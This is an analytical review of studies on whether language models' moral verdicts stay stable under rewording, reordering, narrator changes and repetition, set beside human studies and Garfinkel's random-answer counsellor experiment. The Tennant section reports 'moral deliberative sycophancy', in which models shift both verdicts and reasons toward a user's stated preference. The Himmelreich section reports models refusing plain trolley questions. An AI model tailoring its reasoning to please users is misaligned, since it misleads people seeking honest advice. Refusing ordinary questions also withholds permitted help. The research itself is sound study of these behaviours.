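The trained model reversed its answer half as often when the order of the options was swapped and gave much more direct advice, but it was no better at resisting a one-sided story and slightly worse at understanding fables. It also used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. A reader who mistook conviction for depth would have found the model more impressive after training.

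De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also made the original model steadier without any training, by putting four examples in the prompt. The reversal rate fell to 2.1% with carefully chosen examples and to 4.3% with arbitrary ones. Four arbitrary examples are unlikely to have taught the model much about ethics.

The title of the paper slightly oversimplifies the result. A model that sides with whoever is telling the story is also inconsistent, because it will back one party in a quarrel and then back the other when that party describes the same quarrel. The training barely changed this behavior. The experiment mainly shows that a model can become steadier in one respect without becoming steadier in another. The fable scores are better evidence that a model can be steady without having good judgment, but they fell by only about three points, and the researchers tested a single small model and trained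 each version of it once.

### How stable people are

People who defend a model's changing verdicts often point out that humans change their minds too. To measure how much, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, then repeated the dilemmas six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not".

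In a dilemma called Gas, 20% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other, compared with 16% in Shark and 10% in Footbridge, where the agent can push someone in front of a trolley. Few of these people were just wavering around the middle. The average reversal in both Gas and Shark was about 3.4 points, while the smallest possible reversal is two points, from 3 to 5.

These reversals would support the view if people had thought about the dilemmas during the week and found better reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore invited participants back a third time to check. They also considered whether people had become more confident, or whether such dilemmas are unusually hard to judge consistently. They found no evidence for any of the three explanations, according to Imperfect Cognitions' summary of the research, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022). In *On the Stability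 of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), Rehren had already found that people's agreement with general moral statements was about as unstable as their verdicts on dilemmas, and that reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain the shifts. Some of the reversals may be measurement error, since anyone can misread a question or click carelessly.

Perhaps experts do better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. In a follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two cases in which one death saves five people from a runaway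 boxcar. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into its path. (Some participants read a version with a trapdoor in place of Push.)

The share of participants who rated Switch and Push as equally good or bad was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. Philosophers were no less susceptible to the order than other participants, and those who specialised in ethics were, if anything, more so. Across Push and the trapdoor version, the share of specialists who rated Switch and the other case the same rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second, though there were only 99 specialists and the difference from other philosophers was not significant. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less susceptible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to think about arguments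 on both sides and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies have confirmed the effect of order on philosophers.

A more charitable explanation of the pattern is that participants were trying to be consistent. The order mainly affected ratings of Switch, which tended to match the rating of whichever case came before it. Someone who has just condemned Push may see that Switch also involves killing one person to save five, and so condemn it too. Someone who reads Switch first has no earlier judgment to match. If so, trying to be consistent within one sitting makes judgments inconsistent between sittings. A model that sticks to its first answer throughout a conversation, but gives a different first answer in the next one,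 would show the same pattern.

Explaining an error this way does not make it deep reasoning, because the order of two puzzles still has no bearing on whether it is right to kill someone. Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow, though, that some such effects may be rational. They also asked participants whether they would save 200 people out of 800 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the question described how many people would be saved, and 79% did when it described how many would die. One defence of this difference is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which would make the gamble more attractive in the second version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because experts presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

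Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with 719 people and found that even small changes in how they asked the question could reverse which of two acts people judged more moral, much as shoppers' preferences can reverse. Most framing studies compare different groups of people, so they cannot show how many individuals would change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested the same people under different framings.

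Human instability, then, looks mostly like error, or at least like something nobody has explained as reasoning. This weakens the argument that a model deserves credit for changing its mind because people do it too. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Even if that is true, a model that reverses itself as often as a typical person shares a human weakness.

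### A test for reasoned changes

Some changes of verdict are still clearly reasonable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong see nothing objectionable in saying that one promise ought to be broken and another kept, if keeping the first would do great harm and keeping the second would hurt nobody. But someone who looks for a difference after the fact can nearly always find one, so the view needs a stricter test. A change of verdict counts as reasoned only if a morally relevant difference explains it and that explanation also predicts the verdict in the next case.

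A pair of cases adapted from a Google DeepMind paper can pass this test. In the first, a woman has promised to meet a friend for coffee, and a model says that she should keep the promise. In the second, she gets a call on the way from her child's school, saying that the child has had a medical emergency. The model says that she should go to the child, explaining that the child's need is urgent and the friend can wait. If that is why its verdict changed, the model should tell her to keep the promise after all if the school calls again to say that it confused her child with another pupil, who is already in hospital with his parents. Moving the meeting to a different café should make no difference. If the model gives these verdicts, the evaluator has good evidence that it responded to the child's need.

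One correct prediction could still be luck. Consider a model that ignores the details and says "keep the promise" with probability $p$ in every case. The probability that it answers "keep" in the original case, "break" in the emergency and "keep" after the second call is

$$p \times (1-p) \times p = p^2(1-p)$$

This probability is highest, at about 15%, when $p$ is two-thirds, so an evaluator who runs the three cases once may be fooled fairly often. If she runs them five times, the probability that such a model produces the right pattern every time is less than one in 10,000.

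Suppose a guest discovers that her resort is treating its staff badly and asks a model whether to expose it. She gives one reason to expose it, that other guests deserve to know, and one reason not to, that the staff might lose their jobs. The model tells her to expose the resort if she mentions the jobs first, and to keep quiet if she mentions them last. Only the order of the reasons differs, so the pair appears to fail the consistency test.

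An evaluator could still reasonably defend the model by suggesting that people save their greatest worry for last, in which case the order of the guest's two considerations would be evidence of which matters more to her. But if she says that both matter equally, the order should stop affecting the verdict, and the defence fails if the model still reverses itself.

The test still requires moral judgment, because someone has to decide which differences are relevant. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of research on people, notes that calling a factor morally irrelevant is part of a moral theory, although some factors seem irrelevant on a very wide range of theories. For example, few people would think the choice of café matters, whatever their moral theory.

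### Normative robustness

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) report a large experiment along similar lines, run at Google DeepMind and several universities. They use *normative robustness* to mean steady, reliable reasoning about any question of value. For moral questions, they define it as the capacity to keep reaching acceptable verdicts for appropriate reasons over time and across contexts.

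The researchers simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and two versions of Gemini. A simulated user described a dilemma, gave one reason for an act and one against it, and asked what to do. In some conversations, the user gave the reasons in the opposite order, gave them in separate messages, talked about the weather, stated a preferred answer or introduced a new constraint. Another model scored each final recommendation from −1, "definitely do not do it", to 1, "definitely do it".

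None of the models changed its recommendation because of the weather, and all of them responded to relevant new information. In everyday dilemmas, the average response reached 0.66 points. Claude responded the least. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, new reasons in favour of an act moved its average by only 0.15, although reasons against moved it more. That might be sensible caution about risky acts, but Tennant and colleagues say a model that ignores relevant new information is too rigid.

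The models were much less reliable when only the presentation changed. Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and splitting the reasons across messages reversed it in 10% to 24%. Order had a significant average effect only when the reasons came in separate messages, where the later reason had more influence. The researchers compare this inconsistency to calculating that 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. They set the temperature to 0 but used only one random seed per model because of the cost, so they have no estimate of how much random variation contributed to these figures.

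When the user stated a preferred answer, GPT and the Gemini models moved towards it by up to 0.13 points on average, or 6.5% of the scale, while Claude showed no significant shift. The models that shifted more also used more language justifying the user's preference. Tennant and colleagues call this *moral deliberative sycophancy*, because the model adjusts its reasons as well as its verdict. An evaluator reading one of these conversations would see a verdict with matching reasons, and could not tell that the model would have argued for the opposite verdict if the user had wanted it.

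The experiment measures whether recommendations change when they should, not whether they are correct. Its evidence that models respond to relevant information is also incomplete, because each new constraint was designed to push back against the model's first answer. If the model had told the guest to expose the resort, for example, she might reply that she had no WiFi and was leaving in two hours. A model that then changes its advice may be responding to those facts or just giving in to her objection. Stated preferences had a smaller effect, which suggests that deference is not the whole explanation, but users stated them before the model had given any advice, which is different from objecting afterwards. A better control would have the guest object for an irrelevant reason, such as that the resort has a lovely pool.

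## The view that the instability comes from the test

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend partly on the questionnaire, including its wording, the order of its options and whether it lets them say "it depends". The third view applies this to language models. A model may lean fairly steadily one way on a moral question, while the question's format or the randomness in sampling a single answer changes its recorded verdict. An evaluator who sees a reversal would then learn something about the test, but very little about how well the model reasons.

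If the instability comes from the test, a model's verdicts should change when researchers change the test's format but keep the moral facts the same. A steadier position should appear when they remove the format's influence.

### Why a flip rate needs a noise floor

Suppose a researcher rewords 100 dilemmas and a model reverses its verdict on eight of them. If the model would also have reversed eight verdicts when given the original wording again, the rewording may have had no effect. If it never changes its verdict on a repeat, the rewording caused all eight reversals. The flip rate is 8% in both cases, so researchers can't interpret it without the noise floor, which is the rate at which verdicts change when the wording stays the same.

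Considerable noise can remain at temperature 0. In an experiment from *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two chatbots' answers to 50 general prompts ten times at that setting. On average, 6.4% of its verdicts flipped. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 of the prompts, but on the other ten about a third of repeat runs contradicted each other. The same chatbot still won overall every time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports similarly that rerunning a model judge changed 21.2% of individual outcomes but moved the total score by only about a point. Neither experiment concerned morality, but a moral benchmark's total could also stay steady while just as many individual results change.

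*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes a way to subtract the noise. Researchers run each of five paraphrases 100 times and measure how far the five verdict rates spread. They then take away the spread that chance alone would produce:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = \max\left(0,\; s^2 - \frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}\right)$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the five rates, $\bar{p}$ is their average and $n$ is the number of runs per wording. Suppose five wordings of the dying father's case produce "permissible" in 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of runs. The variance is 0.00625, and chance accounts for 0.0021 of it. The remaining 0.00415 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points between wordings. With ten runs per wording, chance would account for 0.021, which is more than the observed variance, so the researcher could not attribute any of it to the wording.

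### Everyday quarrels, retold

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took their dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or nobody, or asked for more information.

Another model then altered the stories. For surface edits, it removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as the weather. To change the point of view, it retold the story in the first person without the forum's slang, or in the third person about "the main person". Two reviewers checked 100 altered stories and found that each kept the core conflict of its original.

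The researchers also kept some stories the same and changed only the instructions. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system prompt (text that a developer supplies ahead of the user's message), or gave no instructions.

| Verdicts that changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor (three identical runs) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
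| Surface edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| New point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55.0% |

In a larger sample of 1,200 original and altered texts, verdicts matched across the structured formats only 67.6% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that changing the format or the point of view affects verdicts far more than repeating the same test does.

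Their finding that surface edits change verdicts no more often than repetition does should be read with care, because they counted noise and flips differently. A story adds to the noise floor if any of three runs disagrees with the others, but each edited story has only one chance to flip. If a model has two possible verdicts and gives the less usual one in 5% of runs, three runs will disagree in about 14% of stories (3 × 0.05 × 0.95), but a fourth run will differ from the majority in only about 6%. With two possible verdicts, a noise floor counted the same way as flips would be between a third and two-thirds of the published figure. For GPT-4.1 that is 1% to 3%, well below its 7.3% flip rate for surface edits. Surface edits probably did change some of its verdicts, though far fewer than a new point of view did.

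The format figures are probably too high for an ordinary mix of stories. Models blamed the other party in more than half of the full set, and those verdicts are the hardest to change, but Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers of stories for each of four verdicts. Some of the 55% also reflects the difficulty of sorting free-form advice into five categories, since two human annotators agreed on the category only about two-thirds of the time.

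Changing the point of view may not be morally neutral either. The researchers concede that a retelling can change how responsible or deliberate someone seems. A sensible judge might also treat a first-person account as one-sided and a third-person account as impartial. The retellings did shift verdicts towards shared blame or no blame, as one would expect from such a judge, but one can't tell from flip rates whether the models made that inference.

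In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious, and asks whether he was wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three blamed him. The events had not changed, but the new sentence reveals something about his attitude, so defenders of the models could reasonably call the switch good judgment.

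### The trolley problem, reworded

Wording can also make a model appear to have a moral character. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, gave more utilitarian answers to the trolley problem than GPT-4o, which does not reason first. The utilitarian answer is to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o seemed to follow moral rules more closely, and the researchers concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

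In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment and then varied the prompt. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and required a yes or no answer to "Should I pull the lever?" In 100 runs of this prompt, GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time and "no" 17%. It refused in 21% of runs and gave no clear answer in 48%. GPT-4o answered "yes" every time when Himmelreich described the scenario in full, and 99% of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible.

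The low rate of utilitarian answers came mostly from refusals and evasions rather than moral objections to pulling the lever. This is the clearest case of researchers inferring a moral character from an artefact of the test. One evaluator might have read those evasions as a principled reluctance to decide who dies, and another as an inability to reason.

Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice, which may trigger safety training. But by his account, the fully described version differed only in its description and still asked "Should I pull the lever?", so the request alone cannot have caused the refusals. The combination of a bare name and a request for advice may have caused them.

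The rewording does not show that GPT-4o is a utilitarian, either. Many people who believe in strict moral rules think it is permissible to divert the trolley. In the footbridge version, where saving the five means pushing someone to his death, GPT-4o never answered yes under any of the four wordings. Its answers seem to reflect a real and steady distinction between the two cases, which the original trolley prompt had obscured.

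In the footbridge dilemma, refusals hid a tendency to endorse pushing in o3-mini, a reasoning model. It refused the original prompt in 86% of runs, but when given a full description, it never refused and endorsed pushing in 71% of runs.

Himmelreich also found noise that repeating a prompt on one afternoon would miss. The share of runs in which GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although the model version and settings were the same. He suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters, but he had not recorded the identifier that might have confirmed this.

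### "Should" and "should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested the effect of the word "not". They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each with a proposal to accept or reject. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has a chance to rob a store. In some prompts the proposal was that he should rob it, and in others that he should not. A model that accepts one of these proposals ought to reject the other.

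Four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly answered "disagree" whatever the proposal. Across the dilemmas, they accepted 24% of proposals that someone should do the act and 23% of proposals that someone should not, rejecting the other 77%. If rejecting a prohibition counts as support for the act, adding the word "not" appears to raise their support for acts such as robbery from 24% to 77%, so the scoring made a constant habit of disagreeing look like a reversal of their ethics.

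A model could reject both proposals without contradiction by treating the robbery as permissible but not required. Elkins and Chun had two people code 198 answers, and only one answer took that position.

The coding also showed that in 13% of those answers, the reasons supported the opposite of the stated decision. A model might reject the proposal that the repairman should not rob the store and then explain why robbing it would be wrong. The test made this kind of contradiction easier by requiring the decision before the reasons. The researchers deliberately included more answers to negative proposals, so the 13% is not an estimate for models in general. The rate was 32% in the small open models and under 5% in the American and Chinese commercial ones.

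Commercial models were steadier on average, but their answers still swung widely on some dilemmas. When the proposal was phrased negatively, the American models' apparent support rose only from 25% to 34% across all the dilemmas, but from 40% to 98% in the robbery case. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the instability. Reasoning reduced it, at least in Grok 4.1, where the largest swing across four phrasings fell from 47 points to 20.

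These results fit the third view well, but a model that answers "disagree" regardless of the proposal may have no moral position for the test to obscure.

### Separating the position from the answer

To find out whether models do have a position underneath, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. (This is Haonan Huang of Princeton, not Fan Huang, who led the study of changes of ethical framework.)

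A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" may favour the act, the word "yes" or whichever option came first. Huang therefore asked matched questions. Let $p_+$ be how often the model supports an act when "yes" means support, and $p_-$ how often it supports the act when "no" means support. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ estimates the model's position and $b$ the pull of the word "yes", both on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" in 70% of runs and "no" to "Do you oppose?" in 40%. Then $z$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.3, so the word affects its answers more than its slight leaning towards the act does.

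Every model showed at least one pull of this sort. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had pulls of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no pull from words or position. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, GPT-5.6-Luna favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whether that meant approving of an act or opposing it. This bias may also depend on wording, because it fell to 0.13 or less, no longer clearly different from zero, when Huang reworded the opposing questions.

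Apart from these effects, the models' positions were fairly steady. Huang had them rate how acceptable each course of action was on scales that differed in wording, range and direction, and the ratings largely agreed. In another test, the models stated their decisions in their own words, and a separate model recorded which course they had chosen. The tested models committed to a course in 97.5% of answers, and their choices correlated strongly with their ratings (median 0.87).

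This is the best evidence for the third view, because a steadier position appeared once Huang removed the forced choice. But a steady position can still be shallow, and Huang says that coherence does not establish moral competence. The wording of each dilemma also stayed the same, so the experiment cannot show whether the positions would hold if the dilemmas were told differently.

### Contradictions and changes of framework

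The 78% contradiction rate that Nokhiz and colleagues reported comes from a single dilemma, about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. Three models each gave three answers to duty-based prompts, and seven of the nine pairs of answers conflicted. Across all the dilemmas and schools of ethics, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or 18%. The researchers did not repeat any prompt, so they had no measure of how often answers conflict when the prompt stays the same.

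One of the prompts described lying to the mother as a violation of a universal duty, and another described telling her the truth as rigid rule-following that harmed a vulnerable person. Both then asked, "Is this morally correct?", so "this" meant lying in one prompt and telling the truth in the other. In the researchers' worked example, the verdict depended on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. The researchers counted this as a conflict, but many people would accept both statements. The study is better evidence that prompts and scoring can produce contradictions than that models are incoherent.

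The test also seems to cause some changes of framework within a single answer. When Fan Huang and colleagues asked for multiple perspectives at the third step, all three of their models moved towards utilitarianism.

Switching between frameworks may still matter. The researchers took 20 chains of reasoning that kept to one framework and 20 that switched, and challenged each with three kinds of persuasion. The models changed their judgments in 68.3% of challenges to the steady chains and 88.3% of challenges to the switching ones.

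| Kind of persuasion | Steady chains that gave way | Switching chains that gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to consequences | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Appeal to authority | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Emotional manipulation | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Two-thirds of the difference came from the appeal to consequences. The statistical test treated the 120 challenges as independent, although each chain supplied three of them, so the evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.015 suggests. The result also does not show that switching makes a model easier to persuade, because a close case could make a model both more likely to switch and easier to persuade.

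Another of their experiments supports the view that some inconsistency is good reasoning. Six OpenAI models matched the expected answers 60.8% of the time when they reasoned in steps and could draw on any framework, but only 53.4% when they had to keep to one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 53.4% is an average over five assigned frameworks, some of which may have suited a case poorly. Still, it suggests that models that combine frameworks are not simply confused.

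### Whether newer models differ

Many of the largest flip rates come from small models or models released before mid-2025, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. Newer models do better on simple rewording. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. They then reworded the ethically important phrases and tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

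Average flip rates stayed below 9%, compared with 3% for identical repeats, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers reversed the ethical content, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, the flip rate rose sharply. Depth requires this pattern, at least for verdicts. In a separate test that repeated each case ten times, GPT-5.2 gave the same recommendation in at least nine runs on 80% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 92%.

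Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found similar steadiness in five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten reworded pairs, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Over three identical runs, verdicts varied on at most 7 of 100 scenarios, but the ethical theory a model named as its basis varied on as many as 22. Evaluators who check only verdicts may therefore miss some instability in the reasons.

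A model's size affects its performance, as does its age. In Kilov, Guyot and colleagues' trial with irrelevant details, the tiny Qwen2.5 0.5B did much worse than the eight main models, and often did little better than if it had been describing unrelated cases.

But newer models are not steadier in every respect. When Haonan Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks apart, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and the newer GPT-5.6-Luna only 85.6%, both with reasoning off. Claude Opus 4.6 was steady on the medical dilemmas but often reversed its advice when Tennant and colleagues swapped the order of two reasons. Evaluators can't assume that a model that is steady under one kind of change will be steady under another.

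### Close cases

Verdicts are least stable when a model is nearly undecided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that if a model's verdict on a story varied on repetition, it was also more likely to flip after an edit. Verdicts that blamed nobody flipped at least three times as often as verdicts that blamed the other party. In Haonan Huang's experiments, too, words and positions had the most influence when a model rated the two courses of action almost equally.

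A change of format can reverse a model's usual verdict in a close case but not in a clearer one. If the change adds 10 percentage points to the chance of "permissible", a case at 45% moves to 55% and its verdict reverses, while a case at 80% moves to 90% and keeps the same verdict. Defenders of the models can cite reversals in close cases as a sign of good judgment, since a careful person would hesitate over the same kind of case, but these reversals would happen however well or badly the model reasoned.

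The defenders' case would be stronger if models wavered on the cases that divide thoughtful people. Chandak and colleagues tested this by giving their dilemmas to 25 doctors. Across 12 models, the average correlation between the doctors' disagreement and a model's variation was almost exactly zero. Even when the doctors split sharply, a model usually gave the same recommendation every time, though the models often acknowledged values on both sides.

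### How much the test can excuse

Variation that follows irrelevant wording has a pattern, but the pattern does not come from reasoning. Someone who knew that a model tended to answer "no" could predict many of its reversals. An evaluator who did not know this would find them as puzzling as random ones and could mistake them for thought. The third view therefore explains where many reversals come from without ruling out the first view's account of how people interpret them.

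It is also compatible with the second view, since some changes that researchers treat as irrelevant, such as a new narrator, may give a model a reason to judge differently. Researchers can test this in the same way as the order of the resort guest's reasons, by stating the implied fact in both versions, for example that the narrator is impartial.

It is most reasonable to blame the test for instability when the format keeps a model from expressing a position, as the original trolley prompt did with GPT-4o. That explanation is weaker when a model can answer freely and irrelevant wording still changes its conclusion. The wording has then affected the judgment itself, which lacks depth in that respect. This can also affect people who ask for advice, since they rarely try several wordings of a question.

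Models do not always take the same position in free answers as in forced ones. Haonan Huang found close agreement between models' free answers and their ratings, but when van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed their instructions, the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The results probably differ because Huang still asked for a decision between two courses of action, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva supplied only the story. Many models responded with sympathy and practical advice, and 21% of the answers to unaltered stories contained no verdict.

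## Whether readers can tell reasoned answers from random ones

Someone who finds a model's moral answers sensible has evidence of good reasoning only if she would have found answers produced without reasoning less sensible. If evaluators mistake unpredictability for thought, random answers should easily pass as reasoned. But anyone who defends a model's changes of verdict as good reasoning needs readers who can tell a reasoned change from an arbitrary one.

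Bayes' rule gives the value of an impression of depth:

$$\frac{P(\text{reasoned}\mid\text{seems deep})}{P(\text{random}\mid\text{seems deep})} = \frac{P(\text{reasoned})}{P(\text{random})}\times\frac{P(\text{seems deep}\mid\text{reasoned})}{P(\text{seems deep}\mid\text{random})}$$

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks an answer is as likely to be random as reasoned. If 95% of reasoned answers seem deep and only 10% of random ones do, an answer that seems deep has a 90% chance of being reasoned. If 90% of random answers seem deep too, that chance is only 51%.

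### A counsellor with random answers

*Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019) describes an experiment on ten undergraduates. Garfinkel wrote the paper in 1959 and reused the account in his 1967 book *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. He told the students that a psychiatry department was looking for alternatives to psychotherapy. Each student described a serious personal problem to a supposed trainee counsellor, then asked him at least ten yes-or-no questions over an intercom. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded comments in private.

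The counsellor paused before every answer as if to think, but a table of random numbers had already settled what he would say. Students who asked the same number of questions got the same series of answers. Garfinkel printed two sessions in full, one with ten questions and one with twelve, and their first nine answers are identical:

| Answer | Jewish student dating a non-Jewish girl | Student struggling with physics |
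|---|---|---|
| No | Should I keep dating her? | Should I change my major? |
| Yes | Should I discuss it further with my father? | Can I get a physics degree if I have to take nuclear physics? |
| Yes | If he approves but doesn't mean it, should I still date her? | Could I improve my study habits? |
| Yes | Should my mother then find out what he really thinks? | Do I have enough incentive to get the degree? |
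| No | Should I tell the girl about the problem? | Could I study successfully at home? |
| No | If we planned to marry, would it be fair to ask her to convert? | Should I come to school every evening to study? |
| Yes | Should we raise our children in a neutral religion? | Should I study in the campus library? |
| No | Should we move away from our parents? | Can I develop good enough study habits? |
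| No | Should we tell the children about our difference, or let them think we always shared their religion? | Then can I still get a physics degree? |

All ten students got through the session and could sum up the advice afterwards. The first student was told to stop dating the girl, then to go on dating her even if his father secretly objected, and had to reconcile the two answers. He said that the second answer surprised him, and suggested that the counsellor was "not quite aware of my dad". His ninth question offered two alternatives, so "no" did not answer it. He agreed with the answer anyway, explaining that the children ought to be told, though he could just as easily have taken "no" to mean that they should not be.

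At the end, this student said he had interpreted the answers as those of someone "fully meditating over these situations", and that most of them were what he would have told himself.

The physics student was told that he could improve his study habits and, five questions later, that he could not develop good enough ones. He based his next question on the second answer, asking whether he could still get a degree. In the remaining answers, he was told that he should quit school, that he would get an Air Force commission, and that he would never get a degree, although he had just explained that a commission normally required one. He concluded that he should quit and get the commission, "but how I don't know", and consoled himself that inventing, the work he wanted to do, needs no degree. In his summary, he left out the encouraging answers about his studies.

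According to Garfinkel, students who noticed a contradiction in the counsellor's answers decided that he had learned more since, had changed his mind or did not know the problem well enough, or that they had worded the question badly. Some suspected a trick but were reluctant to act on the suspicion. It faded when the answers made sense, and was least likely to last when they matched what the student already wanted to do. When Garfinkel told the students the truth, they were intensely embarrassed.

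The students believed the random answers were reasoned because they excused the oddities, and nothing in the two sessions suggests that the oddities themselves made the counsellor seem deep. The first student blamed the contradictions on the counsellor's ignorance of his family, but he never stopped believing that the counsellor was thinking about him. This resembles Ebert and Wegner's finding that their shuffled triangle looked more thoughtful than the repeating one but no more competent.

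### The documentary method of interpretation

Garfinkel explained the students' behaviour with an idea from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, the *documentary method of interpretation*. A person treats something she sees or hears as evidence, or a "document", of an underlying pattern, then uses that pattern to interpret what comes next. The glossary entry *Documentary method* (Harvey, 2012) lists recognising a postman, a friendly gesture or a promise among Garfinkel's everyday examples. Someone who has taken the man at the gate for a postman will suppose that he is looking for her letters when he stops to look in his bag.

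This reasoning is circular, but it usually works because there usually is a pattern. The students assumed they were getting advice and worked out what the advice must be. They reinterpreted earlier answers in light of new ones, and when an answer puzzled them, they waited for later ones to clear it up. They found it very hard to see the answers as random. Those who became suspicious looked for a pattern of deceit in the answers, so they were still guessing at someone's intentions.

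An evaluator with a stack of transcripts can do the same. After three answers that stress family loyalty, she decides that the model gives special weight to relationships. When the fourth favours telling a painful truth, she interprets this as the honesty that close relatives owe each other. Every transcript now supports her theory because she used the theory to interpret it. As with reasoned changes of verdict, she can only really test the theory by using it to predict the next transcript.

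The students also supplied much of the content they credited to the counsellor. The physics student had asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study. The counsellor said no, and the student reported, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study." Garfinkel found this very common, and all the students were surprised to learn how much of the advice had come from them. A language model writes out its own reasons, so the reader has less to add. But a user who explains her dilemma at length may still credit the model with considerations from her own message.

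### Limits of the experiment

Garfinkel called the experiment a demonstration and designed it to exaggerate the method so he could study it. He had ten students, printed two sessions, and described the rest with words such as "typically" and "many". The procedure also encouraged students to find meaning, since they had to comment on every answer and believed a psychiatry department had arranged the session.

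The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. No student received answers from a counsellor who was trying to help, so nobody knows whether sincere answers would have seemed more sensible than random ones. The experiment gives a rough idea of how often random answers seem thoughtful, but applying Bayes' rule also requires knowing how often reasoned answers do. In the 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's group did make such a comparison, between PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, and a version with random replies.

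Garfinkel had been running similar experiments since 1946, according to *Machine Down*, a history of his work on early chatbots by Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023). They write that participants were often more satisfied with random answers, and suggest that the extra work of interpreting them made people more invested in the conversation. The history describes no matching group that received sincere answers, and without one the finding is less remarkable. They object to calling the participants deluded, because in their view the participants were using the same skills that make any conversation meaningful.

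People who find random answers satisfying are not necessarily mistaken. The physics student compared the session to something people should learn to do as children: ask themselves a question, give themselves an answer and work out why it might hold. Random answers could help someone think this way, much as a coin toss can show a person which side they were hoping for. It would be wrong, though, to attribute that person's reasoning to the source of the answers.

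People can also follow advice without benefiting from it. In the trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), eight groups talked to a chatbot about an area of their lives, and a control group talked to one about hobbies. Participants followed the advice, but it did not improve their well-being. Garfinkel's students might likewise have felt helped by any conversation in which someone seemed to listen.

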